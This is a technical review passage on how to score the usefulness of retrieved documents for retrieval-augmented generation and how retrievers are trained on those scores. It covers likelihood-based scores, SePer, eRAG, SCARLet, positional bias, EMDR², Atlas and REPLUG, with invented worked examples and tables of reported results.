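*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning model's success rate as this average, without the document. A program can estimate it by sampling several reasoning chains, placing the gold answer after each one, computing the answer's probability by teacher forcing, and averaging the probabilities. Scoring the gold answer directly after the question amounts to using an empty chain.

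Suppose the question is how old the composer of *The Magic Flute* was at its premiere. Mozart was 35, and working this out requires his birth date, the premiere date and a subtraction. The numbers below are invented, based on the assumption that "35" has a probability of 0.96 after a reasoning chain with both dates right and 0.04 after any other chain.

| | No document | Passage giving both dates | Passage about a run of 35 performances |
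|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "35" straight after the question | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chains with both dates right | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Probability of "35" after reasoning | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

If the generator reasons before answering, only the passage with the dates is useful. Scoring the answer's likelihood before any reasoning ranks the irrelevant passage higher, because that passage makes the number 35 more likely without helping the generator work out the age.

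Averages over chains, like averages over questions, have to use probabilities rather than their logarithms. If "35" has a probability of 0.80 after one chain and 0.02 after another, the mean is 0.41, with a logarithm of −0.89. Averaging the two logarithms gives −2.07, which corresponds to a probability of 0.13. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that estimating the log-probability from a few sampled chains gives values that are too low on average, so they checked their one-chain estimates with 32 chains. Using 32 chains for each of 20 documents would take 640 chains per question, which removes most of the speed advantage of teacher forcing.

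Reasoning can also make the wording problem worse. If the model's reasoning concludes that "the FBI" was responsible, its answer will probably repeat that form. The gold answer "Federal Bureau of Investigation" may then have almost no probability, even though the conclusion is correct.

### How often reasoning changes the answer

The mismatch matters most on tasks that need calculation. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made four Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B give an answer before any reasoning and again after each sentence of reasoning. The answer stayed the same from start to finish in 50% to 68% of cases on multiple-choice questions, depending on the model and its settings, but in only 8% to 31% on mathematics problems with numeric answers.

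These figures understate how often the immediate answer matches the final one, because a model can change its answer and then change back. When Datta and colleagues ignored brief changes, the ranges rose to 59–73% and 13–38%. Their headline result, that the smallest Qwen model changes its answer in only 32% of cases, is an average that includes choosing a software tool, where the model almost never changed its answer.

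Ariel and colleagues also found large differences in mathematics. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, scored 16.0 points higher on numeric competition problems when it reasoned than when it had to answer at once. On HotpotQA, with ten passages in the prompt, reasoning added a median of only 0.7 points across the open models. Immediate scoring may therefore be reasonable when the answer is in the passages and the model mainly has to find it.

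A small difference in average accuracy can hide many changed answers. Sarfati and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events, with retrieved articles in its prompt. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 points, yet its immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer on just 67% of the test questions. Agreement was 64% and 56% on two sets of questions unlike its training data. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time, so many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another. Such changes don't affect accuracy, but they may affect a score based on margins, since the strongest rival is different.

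This is the closest of these tests to retrieval, but the articles contained the gold answer for only a small share of the questions. It also compares answers rather than individual documents' scores. Two sets of probabilities could produce the same answer for most questions and still rank the documents differently.

Training can weaken the link between a model's answers before and after reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) used medical exam questions to measure the probability that a model gave, before reasoning, to the option it eventually chose. That probability averaged 0.75 for the original model and 0.64 after the model had learned from another model's reasoning.

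Documents may also be less useful to a model that reasons. On difficult reasoning tests, *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) found that standard retrieval modestly improved instruction-tuned models, while the corresponding reasoning models often gained little or got worse. A document can therefore make immediate answers more accurate without improving answers given after reasoning. Matching the test to the real system is also becoming harder. Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off.

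### SePer: grouping sampled answers by meaning

SePer, short for *semantic perplexity*, replaces the probability of one wording with the probability of a meaning. Dai and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers from the model and record the probability of each.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each *entails* the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A small separate model judges this.
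3. Find the group that matches the gold answer and add up the probabilities of its answers.
4. Repeat the procedure with the document in the prompt and subtract the result without it.

A softer version skips the grouping. It multiplies each answer's probability by the entailment model's score for how well the answer matches the gold one, then adds up the results.

As printed, step 3 of the algorithm adds the probability of every sample, so ten samples of the same answer with a probability of 0.9 would total 9. Dividing by the total for all ten samples keeps the result below 1 but favours common answers twice, since they have higher probabilities and appear more often among the samples. Counting each distinct wording once gives a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer. The simplest unbiased estimate is the share of samples that match the gold answer.

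That share is also the accuracy of the sampled answers, as judged by the entailment model, so SePer is close to the direct measure of usefulness, which is to generate answers and mark them. It can also handle full sentences and reasoning, provided the program extracts the final answer from each reply. For such replies, SePer should count samples instead of adding their probabilities, because the probability of a whole reply with hundreds of reasoning tokens is close to zero.

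The gold answer is still necessary because the share of samples in the largest group is not always a reliable estimate of accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it worked well for models without instruction tuning when they answered in a word or a sentence, but was not reliable for instruction-tuned models or for any model that reasoned first.

### What SePer's correlations measure

Dai and colleagues tested the score with Llama 2 7B, an early chat model from Meta. They recorded how much each measure changed when the model read a passage. The table gives the Pearson correlation between that change and the passage's label, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares with the gold answer. The questions in the last four sets need facts from several passages.

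| Question set | Exact match | ROUGE | SePer (soft version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.454 | 0.691 | 0.769 |
| MS MARCO | 0.197 | 0.443 | 0.533 |
| SQuAD | 0.422 | 0.808 | 0.905 |
| 2WikiQA | 0.307 | 0.482 | 0.584 |
| HotpotQA | 0.392 | 0.578 | 0.660 |
| IIRC | 0.303 | 0.399 | 0.461 |
| MuSiQue | 0.298 | 0.489 | 0.559 |

SePer has the highest correlation on every set. Its correlation is much higher than that of exact match, but exact match is a weak baseline for a chat model because it marks a correct answer wrong if the model adds a few words. ROUGE gives such answers partial credit, and SePer's correlation is only 0.06 to 0.10 higher than ROUGE's.

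These results are also limited because the labels come from human judgements of the passages, not from changes in accuracy. For single-passage questions, a passage gets 1 if annotators marked it positive and 0 if they marked it negative. Dai and colleagues removed questions the model could already answer, but didn't check whether each positive passage led to a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues' results on human-chosen passages suggest that a score that tracked usefulness perfectly would disagree with many of these labels.

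For questions with several steps, each of the *n* required passages gets a label of 1/*n*, as if every passage contributed equally. One of the study's examples shows how unrealistic this can be. For a question about whether a mosque and a mansion in Istanbul are in the same neighbourhood, the passage about the mosque raised SePer by 0.10, the one about the mansion by 0.15, and both together by 0.70. Each passage has a label of 0.5, although most of the benefit came from having both.

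The study also reports a correlation of just 0.008 for perplexity on Natural Questions. Although perplexity is a function of likelihood, this baseline measures only how uncertain the model is about its own output and doesn't use the gold answer. The low correlation therefore isn't evidence against gold-answer likelihood. Dai and colleagues don't report a correlation for gold-answer likelihood, so we can't tell from the study whether grouping answers by meaning improves on it.

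### Cost and the entailment model

With 20 documents and ten samples per prompt, SePer needs 210 generated answers per question, including ten without a document, whereas gold-answer likelihood needs 21 forward passes. Dai and colleagues report that SePer takes 0.24 seconds to score the effect of retrieval, compared with 0.88 to 7.45 seconds for commercial models that rate a document's contribution directly. They timed only ten questions. They also list SePer as free, which leaves out the cost of the computer that runs it.

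Ten samples were enough for the study's correlations, which were within 1% of those with 20 samples. Ten are less adequate for comparing two documents on one question, because the share of correct answers can have a standard error of 16 percentage points. This noise averages out over thousands of passages, but not when a system has to choose between two documents.

SePer also depends on the entailment model to recognize correct answers. On answers to Natural Questions from five systems, this model agreed with human markers 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 80% to 90% for text matching and 91% to 95% for GPT-4. The entailment model did worst on answers from Bing Chat and ChatGPT, possibly because those answers contained more text beyond what the question required.

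Extra detail is a particular problem for the grouping step. "Charles Darwin, in 1859" entails "Charles Darwin", but not vice versa, so a strict test of mutual entailment would put these two correct answers in different groups. The softer version can still credit the longer answer because it only measures how well each answer entails the gold one.

Dai and colleagues repeated their calculations with seven entailment models, the smallest with 86 million parameters. The resulting scores correlated with each other at above 0.85 on single-fact questions and above 0.7 on multi-step questions. The choice of entailment model therefore makes little difference on single-fact questions. But all seven models were trained on the same dataset, MNLI, so the scores may correlate partly because the models make the same mistakes.

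## Do scores for single documents predict the answer from several?

A generator usually reads several documents at once, while gold-answer likelihood usually scores them one at a time. These single-document scores predict the answer generated from the whole set only moderately well, even when they come from grading generated answers instead of from probabilities. A document's contribution depends on the other documents in the prompt and on its position among them.

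### Separate gains don't add up

Write *v(S)* for the probability of a correct answer when the model reads the set of passages *S*. Adding up separate scores assumes that

$$v(\{A,B\}) - v(\varnothing) = [v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)] + [v(\{B\}) - v(\varnothing)].$$

The table gives three invented pairs of passages for which scores for the single passages do not predict the answer from both. For the complementary pair, the question is how old the composer of *The Magic Flute* was at its premiere. Passage A gives Mozart's date of birth and passage B gives the date of the premiere. For the other two pairs, the question is what year the opera premiered. The redundant passages both state the year, and the distractor describes a later production.

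| | Complementary pair | Redundant pair | Good passage (A) and distractor (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A alone | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B alone | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| A and B together | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| **Sum of separate gains** | **0.05** | **1.10** | **0.50** |
| **Gain from both** | **0.80** | **0.58** | **0.25** |

The two dates together are nearly enough to answer the question, though each is almost useless alone. For the redundant pair, adding both gains to the starting probability of 0.30 would give an impossible probability of 1.40. The distractor lowers the probability by only 0.05 on its own, because the model would probably have been wrong anyway, but by 0.30 when it appears with the good passage. If answers are marked only as right or wrong, a distractor scores zero on any question the model gets wrong without documents, even if it would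 cancel the effect of a good passage.

These effects can lead a system to choose the wrong set. Suppose a second biography also gives Mozart's date of birth and scores 0.13. A system with room for two passages would take both biographies and leave out the passage about the premiere. Dai and colleagues' question about the mosque and the mansion is a real case where passages complement each other.

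Standard ranking measures also miss these effects, since five relevant passages with nearly identical content get a perfect NDCG. In *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to score each set as a whole, on criteria that include whether the passages complement, repeat or contradict one another. On multi-step questions, the best of the 12 rerankers they tested reached about 46% of the maximum score.

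Across reranking methods, this score's average for each method had a correlation of 0.92 with the average quality of the generated answers; the correlation wasn't calculated across individual questions. The score also covers relevance and agreement with the reference answer, so the correlation doesn't show how much interactions between passages matter.

### eRAG: marking the answer from each document

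In *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) tested how well results for single documents predict those of the full system. Their method, eRAG, gives the generator one retrieved document at a time, grades the answer, and uses the grade as the document's label. A standard ranking measure, such as precision, which is the average label, then combines the labels into a score for the whole list.

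They compared this score with the generator's mark after it read all 50 documents. The comparison uses *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of question pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The table gives tau for precision, with documents from BM25, a retriever that matches words.

| Source of the labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER |
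|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human provenance labels | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.043 |
| Document contains the answer text | 0.353 | 0.276 | 0.396 | – |
| Relevance judged by Mistral 7B | 0.028 | 0.137 | −0.004 | 0.021 |
| eRAG | 0.529 | 0.484 | 0.594 | 0.329 |

eRAG's labels tracked the full system much better than the human *provenance labels*, which record where annotators found the evidence. But the human labels were at a disadvantage, because they applied to whole documents, and Salemi and Zamani counted every passage in a labelled document as relevant.

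The gap between 0.529 and a perfect 1 also overstates eRAG's errors, because the full system's answers on Natural Questions are either right or wrong, and many pairs of questions therefore tie. With the usual correction for ties, a score that ranks every success above every failure reaches only about 0.71 if half of the answers are right.

The correlation fell as the generator read more documents, which is clearer evidence of the problem. Salemi and Zamani attribute this to eRAG labeling each document independently, while the generator uses information from all of them.

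Their main generator was T5-small, which has 60 million parameters and is much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter models in SpecUBench. A T5 model with 220 million parameters gave similar correlations. Both used Fusion-in-Decoder, which encodes each document separately and combines them only when writing the answer. When T5-small instead read all the documents in one prompt, as most current generators do, the correlation was slightly but consistently lower.

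Surprisingly, eRAG did best on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two documents. Perhaps such a small generator succeeded mainly on questions it could answer from one passage or from memory.

Saleminezhad and colleagues tested eRAG on three newer models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each reading ten passages. For Llama 3.1-8B, eRAG's rank correlation with correct answers was 0.43 on Natural Questions and 0.37 on TriviaQA, but only 0.05 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. The correlation averaged 0.25 over five datasets, below the 0.45 for the measure that uses only the rank of the first relevant passage. eRAG's advantage over relevance labels in the 2024 study was therefore not reproduced in this setting.

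These results limit what gold-answer likelihood can do. eRAG grades the answers the generator writes, so its labels already reflect the effects of rival answers and early wrong tokens. If likelihood perfectly predicted whether each document alone leads to a correct answer, it would only reproduce those labels, and the gap between one document and several would remain. Likelihood varies continuously, so it could in principle detect a document that supplies one step of a two-step answer. But the gain of 0.03 from Mozart's date of birth falls within the range that *InfoGain-RAG* treats as negligible.

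### Removing passages from a shared prompt

One remedy is to score each passage while others are present. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, do this in a method called SCARLet. For each question, the program makes 64 versions of the prompt, leaving out each passage with a probability of one half. It scores the gold answer under every version, then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which passages are present:

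$$z \approx \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k.$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if passage *i* is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and the fitted coefficient *α<sub>i</sub>* is the passage's score. The fit is a ridge regression, which discourages extreme coefficients. The quantity *z* is the sum of the gold tokens' logits under teacher forcing, so it doesn't depend on the logits of competing tokens.

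If all four combinations of two passages are equally common and there is no ridge penalty, each passage's coefficient is the average of its gain alone and its gain when the other passage is present. The table applies this to the invented pairs, using probabilities instead of logits.

| Passage | Gain alone | Gain beside the other passage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.405 |
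| Date of premiere | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.395 |
| Either redundant passage | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Good passage, paired with the distractor | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.425 |
| Distractor | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.175 |

Both dates now get high scores, and the distractor's score reflects how much it reduces the good passage's benefit. The gain from adding a passage when the other is already present is its leave-one-out score, which some retriever training uses as a target. Each passage in the redundant pair scores only 0.03, although removing both would cause a drop of 0.58.

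For two passages, the average is also the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The Shapley value of a passage is the average of what it adds across every order in which the passages could enter the prompt, and the values always sum to the joint gain. Calculating it exactly for 20 passages requires scoring more than a million subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) approximates it with at most ten model calls per passage, or 200 for 20 passages.

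SCARLet's coefficients differ from Shapley values when there are more than two passages, and they can be very small when passages repeat the same information. Suppose each of five passages states the answer, so any one is enough. Each passage then matters only when the other four are absent, which happens in one prompt out of 16. Its coefficient is about 6% of the gain from all five together, while its Shapley value is 20%. All five could rank below a passage that adds a minor detail.

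Xu and colleagues tested the scores on sets of ten passages that mix correct passages with false and irrelevant ones. With Llama 3 8B, SCARLet's ranking had an NDCG@5 of 83 to 85 on the three question sets. Asking the model to rank the passages gave 32 to 77, and methods based on attention or gradients gave 22 to 53. Using the model's own answer instead of the gold one lowered NDCG@5 by only about two to three points.

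Xu and colleagues did not test single-passage likelihood, so their results don't show that removing passages from a shared prompt works better than scoring each one alone. The labels also record whether a passage was correct, not whether it changed the model's answer.

They then trained retrievers on the scores. GPT-4o wrote questions for several tasks from the same group of related passages, so that the retriever could learn what each task requires. With the top three passages, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 41.6% with the original BGE retriever to 47.0% with the trained version, but on FEVER it fell from 83.5% to 81.3%. One HotpotQA question required finding the writer of a film featuring a certain actor. Training moved the passage about the film from eighth place to third, although the passage matched the question's wording poorly.

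Starting from a different retriever, Contriever, SCARLet beat REPLUG on HotpotQA by 1.6 points with Llama and 1.4 with Qwen2.5-3B. REPLUG scores passages separately. Each test had 1,000 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The methods also used different training data, so even a reliable difference would not show that scoring passages together caused it.

*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids repeated runs of the generator. A language model splits a written answer into key points and judges how well each source supports each point. The value of a set is the weighted sum, over key points, of the support from its best source:

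$$v(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} s_{ij}.$$

Under this formula, two sources that support the same point share the credit, while the values of sources that support different points add up. But one source can never make another more valuable, so the formula cannot represent the complementary pair in the opening table, where each date is valuable only together with the other.

### Crediting documents from the model's reasoning

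Saleminezhad and colleagues' method, *Trace Utility Gain* (TUG), takes its scores from a single run. The model reads all the numbered passages, reasons step by step, and cites a passage for each step. If the passages don't contain enough evidence, the model declines to answer.

In the simplest version, a cited passage scores 1 and an uncited one scores 0. The program reduces or removes the credit when the model declines to answer. The main version, TUG-Cite, also uses the model's confidence. TUG-Role asks the model to label each passage as support, background or irrelevant. It gives more credit to citations in steps that share words with the final answer, and subtracts credit when the model cites a passage only to reject it. The program then averages the passage scores to score the set.

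The table gives average rank correlations between these set scores and correct answers over five datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRAG | 0.251 | 0.220 | 0.217 |
| UDCG | 0.448 | 0.349 | 0.391 |
| TUG-Cite | 0.641 | 0.598 | 0.600 |

TUG-Cite or TUG-Role had the highest correlation for every combination of model and dataset. Both need one generated answer per question and no gold answer, while eRAG needs one generated answer per passage.

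Some of this advantage may come from detecting when the model declines to answer, rather than from crediting the right passages. A model that declines is unlikely to be marked correct, and the TUG score is low in those cases. The comparison doesn't include a score based on declining alone, which would show how much the citations add.

The correlations also apply to whole sets, so they don't show that individual passages are scored correctly. A model that relies on a distractor will cite and credit it. Even with the role labels, 12% of cited passages were ones the model had labeled background or irrelevant. Saleminezhad and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether a cited passage caused the answer. Removing the passage and running the model again would test this directly.

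Long lists are still difficult when passages are scored in context. TUG-Cite's correlation was highest with three to five passages, depending on the dataset, and generally fell as the number rose to nine.

### Where the document stands in the prompt

A document that helps when it is alone or first may help much less in a later position. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Lost at the End* with questions about images. They kept the question, the distractors and their order fixed, and moved only the passage containing the answer. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 496 questions from the InfoSeek dataset.

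| Passages in the prompt | Answer passage first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.4 | – | – |
| 3 | 48.0 | 40.3 | 41.1 |
| 5 | 47.0 | 37.3 | 34.7 |
| 10 | 45.2 | 32.3 | 28.6 |
| 20 | 43.5 | 26.6 | 26.0 |

With the answer passage first, adding nine distractors lowered accuracy by about 9 points. Moving the passage from first to last lowered it by another 17. Across three models and two question sets, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher with the answer passage first than with it last. Removing the image didn't shrink this gap in any of the three cases tested, so the effect doesn't depend on the image. The gap was smaller, at 10.5 points, for a model with 32 billion parameters.

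Wrong answers often came from the first passage. In one test, nine distractors ran from least to most similar to the question, followed by the passage containing the answer. The model took its wrong answer from the first and least similar distractor 73 times, and from the most similar one 7 times.

Position also affects how much a redundant passage adds. On 240 questions with two answer passages, accuracy was 50.8% with one of them in first place and 53.8% with the other added in last place, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With the two passages in the middle and last places, accuracy was 41.7%, lower than with one passage in first place. The two passages nearly always came from the same article and both contained the answer, so the experiment doesn't test questions that need two different facts.

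Other models favour other positions. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that with 20 passages, Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, was right 62.8% of the time when the answer passage came first, 51.3% when it came fifteenth and 63.5% when it came last. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) compares a Transformer, the usual design for language models, with two state-space models, which carry earlier text forward in a compressed memory. All three favoured the end of the prompt over the middle, but only the Transformer also favoured the beginning. Changing the prompt template cut the Transformer's advantage at the beginning from 7 points to 0.5.

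When two documents disagree, the one that comes first usually has more influence on the answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six models on biomedical questions with one correct and one incorrect document. Every model was more accurate when the correct document came first, by 2 to 19 points and by 11 on average.

Scoring documents one at a time doesn't completely remove position effects, because the position of the evidence within a document also matters. Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, found that medical models that read images and text were more accurate when the evidence was in the last fifth of the document.

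Position may matter much less in a working system than in these experiments. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found only a marginal effect with passages from real retrievers. A weak position reduces the influence of distractors as well as useful passages, and over 60% of queries had at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten. Arranging passages according to the model's positional bias did no better than shuffling them. Liu and colleagues found no reliable gain from moving the answer passage from its retrieved position to first place, perhaps because the retriever had often ranked it high already.

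The position studies measured the accuracy of written answers, not gold-answer likelihood, but a likelihood computed with the document alone or first probably also fails to show how useful the document is later in a full prompt. The ranking would still be right if every score were too high by the same amount, but one passage may keep its effect in tenth place while another loses it, and scores computed in first place cannot distinguish them.

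SCARLet's method reduces this problem, but a passage's coefficient partly reflects its position in the prompt as well as its content, because removing earlier passages moves later ones up. Shuffling the passages for each version of the prompt would average out this effect, but the score would then describe the passage in a typical position rather than the one it will have in use.

Ma and colleagues instead train the generator to read 20 shuffled passages and give the same answer it gave when it read the answer passage alone. For Vicuna-7B, average accuracy across five positions of the answer passage rose from 56.6% to 65.3%, and accuracy in the worst position from 51.3% to 58.4%, but accuracy fell by 4.4 points when the answer passage came first. Because the model is trained to reproduce its single-document answer, single-document scores should also better predict its answer from the full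 prompt, but Ma and colleagues did not test such scores.

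## How are retrievers trained on the score, and what do they gain?

Training on gold-answer likelihood teaches a retriever to rank documents higher when they make a language model more likely to give the gold answer. This training needs questions with answers, but no labels on the documents. It has raised accuracy by up to 12 points when the retriever was initially weak, and by less than one point in some stronger systems. In a large comparison from 2025, retrievers trained on likelihood did worse than those trained on either human labels or a language model's judgements of usefulness.

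### Documents as hidden variables

A *dense retriever* turns the question and each document into a list of numbers, and scores the document by how well the two lists match. For training, a softmax converts the scores of the top *K* documents into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_R(d_k \mid q) = \frac{\exp(s_k/\theta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j/\theta)}.$$

Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is the score of document *k*, and *θ* is a temperature, which works as it does in sampling.

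Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, treated the document as a hidden variable. In their model, the system first draws a document at random according to these probabilities and then predicts the answer from it. The probability of the answer is a sum over documents:

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_k p(a \mid q, d_k)\, p_R(d_k \mid q).$$

During pre-training, the "question" was a sentence with some words masked out, and the "answer" was the missing words. Training raises the logarithm of this sum, which changes each document's score in proportion to

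$$p_R(d_k \mid q)\left[\frac{p(a \mid q, d_k)}{p(a \mid q)} - 1\right].$$

In REALM, training raises a document's retrieval score if the masked words are more likely given that document than the weighted average across the retrieved documents, and lowers it if they are less likely. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes this as rewarding or discouraging the retriever according to whether the text helps predict the masked words. The RAG model that Lewis and colleagues published in 2020 also treated documents as hidden variables, but its retriever had already been trained on labelled passages.

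Both models predict from one document at a time, which keeps the sum short. A generator that reads 50 documents together would need a sum over every possible set of 50. Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever*, avoided this with an objective in two parts, called EMDR²:

$$\log p(a \mid q, D_K) + \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{SG}\left[p(a \mid q, d_k)\right] p_R(d_k \mid q).$$

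The first part trains the generator to produce the gold answer from the whole set *D<sub>K</sub>*. The second trains the retriever on likelihoods that the same generator computes from single documents. *SG* (stop-gradient) treats these likelihoods as constants, so the generator doesn't adapt to reading one document at a time.

The table gives the percentage of test answers that exactly matched a gold answer. In every row, the generator was a small T5 model that was trained to answer from 50 passages and used greedy decoding.

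| Retriever | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained without labels, then frozen | 40.1 | 59.8 | 40.2 |
| Also trained on labelled passages, then frozen | 50.4 | 68.8 | 46.8 |
| Pre-trained without labels, then EMDR² | 52.5 | 71.4 | 48.7 |

EMDR² scored 12.4 points higher on Natural Questions than the same retriever without this training, but only 2.1 points higher than a retriever trained on labelled passages. On the development questions, the retriever's top-50 recall started at 66.4%, 82.3% or 84.5%, depending on its earlier training, but reached 86.3% in all three cases.

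### The language model as a teacher

Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, compared EMDR² with methods in which the retriever imitates a target distribution that comes from the language model. In *perplexity distillation*, each document's target is its share of the total likelihood:

$$P_k = \frac{p(a \mid q, d_k)}{\sum_j p(a \mid q, d_j)}.$$

Training then minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target to the retriever's own probabilities:

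$$KL(P \parallel p_R) = \sum_k P_k \log \frac{P_k}{p_R(d_k \mid q)}.$$

This is zero when the two distributions are the same, so the retriever learns to give each document a probability proportional to its likelihood. EMDR²'s retriever term is instead highest when all the probability goes to the single document with the highest likelihood, as Izacard and colleagues point out.

Perplexity distillation and EMDR² train the retriever differently on the invented documents from the Darwin example, which have gold-answer probabilities of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.18. Perplexity distillation sets target retrieval probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If the retriever starts with a probability of one third for each document, both methods first push it in the same direction. Once it reaches the targets, perplexity distillation stops changing it, while EMDR² keeps moving the probabilities towards 1, 0 and 0.

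Sachan and colleagues had already tried the objective that Atlas calls perplexity distillation. On development questions, training with it gave slightly lower accuracy than EMDR² on Natural Questions (49.9% against 50.4%) and TriviaQA (69.6% against 71.1%). On WebQuestions, which has far fewer training questions, training diverged and accuracy was 28.8%, against 49.9% for EMDR².

None of these objectives uses the likelihood of the gold answer without a document. In the Darwin example that likelihood was 0.27. The third document lowers it, yet still gets a target of 0.17. Because the targets always sum to 1, a retriever whose candidates are all harmful is trained to rank the least harmful one highest.

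*Leave-one-out distillation* turns leave-one-out scores into targets:

$$P_k = \frac{1/p(a \mid q, D_K \setminus \{d_k\})}{\sum_j 1/p(a \mid q, D_K \setminus \{d_j\})}.$$

A document has a high target if the gold answer becomes improbable without it. This method is closer to how the generator works, since the generator reads *K* − 1 documents at a time instead of one, but it also takes more computation. The table shows both kinds of distillation for two of the invented pairs from the discussion of document sets, each with an added passage that has no effect.

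| Passage | Answer probability, passage alone | Answer probability, passage removed | Perplexity distillation target | Leave-one-out target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Date of premiere | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| No effect | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| | | | | |
| First redundant passage | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Second redundant passage | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
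| No effect | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Leave-one-out distillation reflects the need for both dates, which perplexity distillation barely does. Perplexity distillation does better with redundant passages, because leave-one-out distillation gives them almost the same target as the passage with no effect.

### Ratios, differences and the temperature

REPLUG, the system that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, also trains a retriever to match a target. Its training method, REPLUG LSR (for "LM-supervised retrieval"), computes the target by applying a softmax to the probabilities themselves:

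$$Q_k = \frac{\exp\left(p(a \mid q, d_k)/\beta\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(p(a \mid q, d_j)/\beta\right)}, \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

Perplexity distillation compares two likelihoods by their ratio, while this formula uses their difference. The table shows the target for the first of two documents.

| Probability of the answer with each document | Atlas | REPLUG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
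| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

For short answers, REPLUG's target tracks accuracy better because accuracy under sampling depends on differences in probability rather than ratios. In the first row, Atlas gives one document 100 times the weight of the other, although choosing it adds less than one percentage point to accuracy. In the second row, the better document adds 40 points.

The temperature *β* controls how strongly differences in probability affect the targets. With *β* = 1 instead of 0.1, the document with a probability of 0.8 would have a target of 0.60 instead of 0.98. Atlas's targets can also have a temperature, *T*. Dividing the log-probabilities by *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, so a *T* below 1 exaggerates the ratios between probabilities and a *T* above 1 shrinks them. Izacard and colleagues suggest adjusting the temperature for long outputs, whose perplexity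 may vary little from one document to another.

REPLUG's printed formula barely distinguishes between documents when the text is long. Shi and colleagues trained on continuations of 128 tokens. Even if every token had a probability of 0.5, the whole continuation would have a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>. The differences between documents would then be practically zero, so each of the 20 retrieved documents would have a target of 5%. The training did improve the retriever, so the program probably used a length correction that is missing from the printed formula.

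The two methods also measure the mismatch in opposite directions. Atlas minimizes KL(*P* ∥ *p<sub>R</sub>*), which mainly penalizes the retriever for giving low probability to a document that has high probability under the target. REPLUG minimizes KL(*p<sub>R</sub>* ∥ *Q*), which mainly penalizes it for giving high probability to a document that has low probability under the target. The two directions have the same optimum if the retriever can match the target exactly, but they can lead to different retriever distributions if it can't.

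### Lower loss, similar accuracy in Atlas

Izacard and colleagues tested the objectives on a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. They pre-trained the model and retriever together on masked text, then fine-tuned them on 64 or 1,024 examples per task. The loss in the table is for predicting masked text. The averages combine scores on Natural Questions, FEVER and a dialogue task.

| Retriever during pre-training | Loss | Average, 64 examples | Average, 1,024 examples |
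|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.823 | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Attention distillation | 0.780 | 43.0 | 51.4 |
| EMDR² | 0.783 | 43.3 | 49.6 |
| Perplexity distillation | 0.783 | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| Leave-one-out distillation | 0.766 | 43.7 | 50.8 |

Attention distillation takes its target from the model's attention weights instead of its likelihood. All four objectives lowered the loss compared with a fixed retriever. If the loss is the usual average negative log-probability per token, the typical masked token became about 4% to 6% more probable. With 64 examples, the average score rose by 0.8 to 3.5 points. With 1,024, three of the four scored slightly below the fixed retriever, including leave-one-out distillation, which had the lowest loss.

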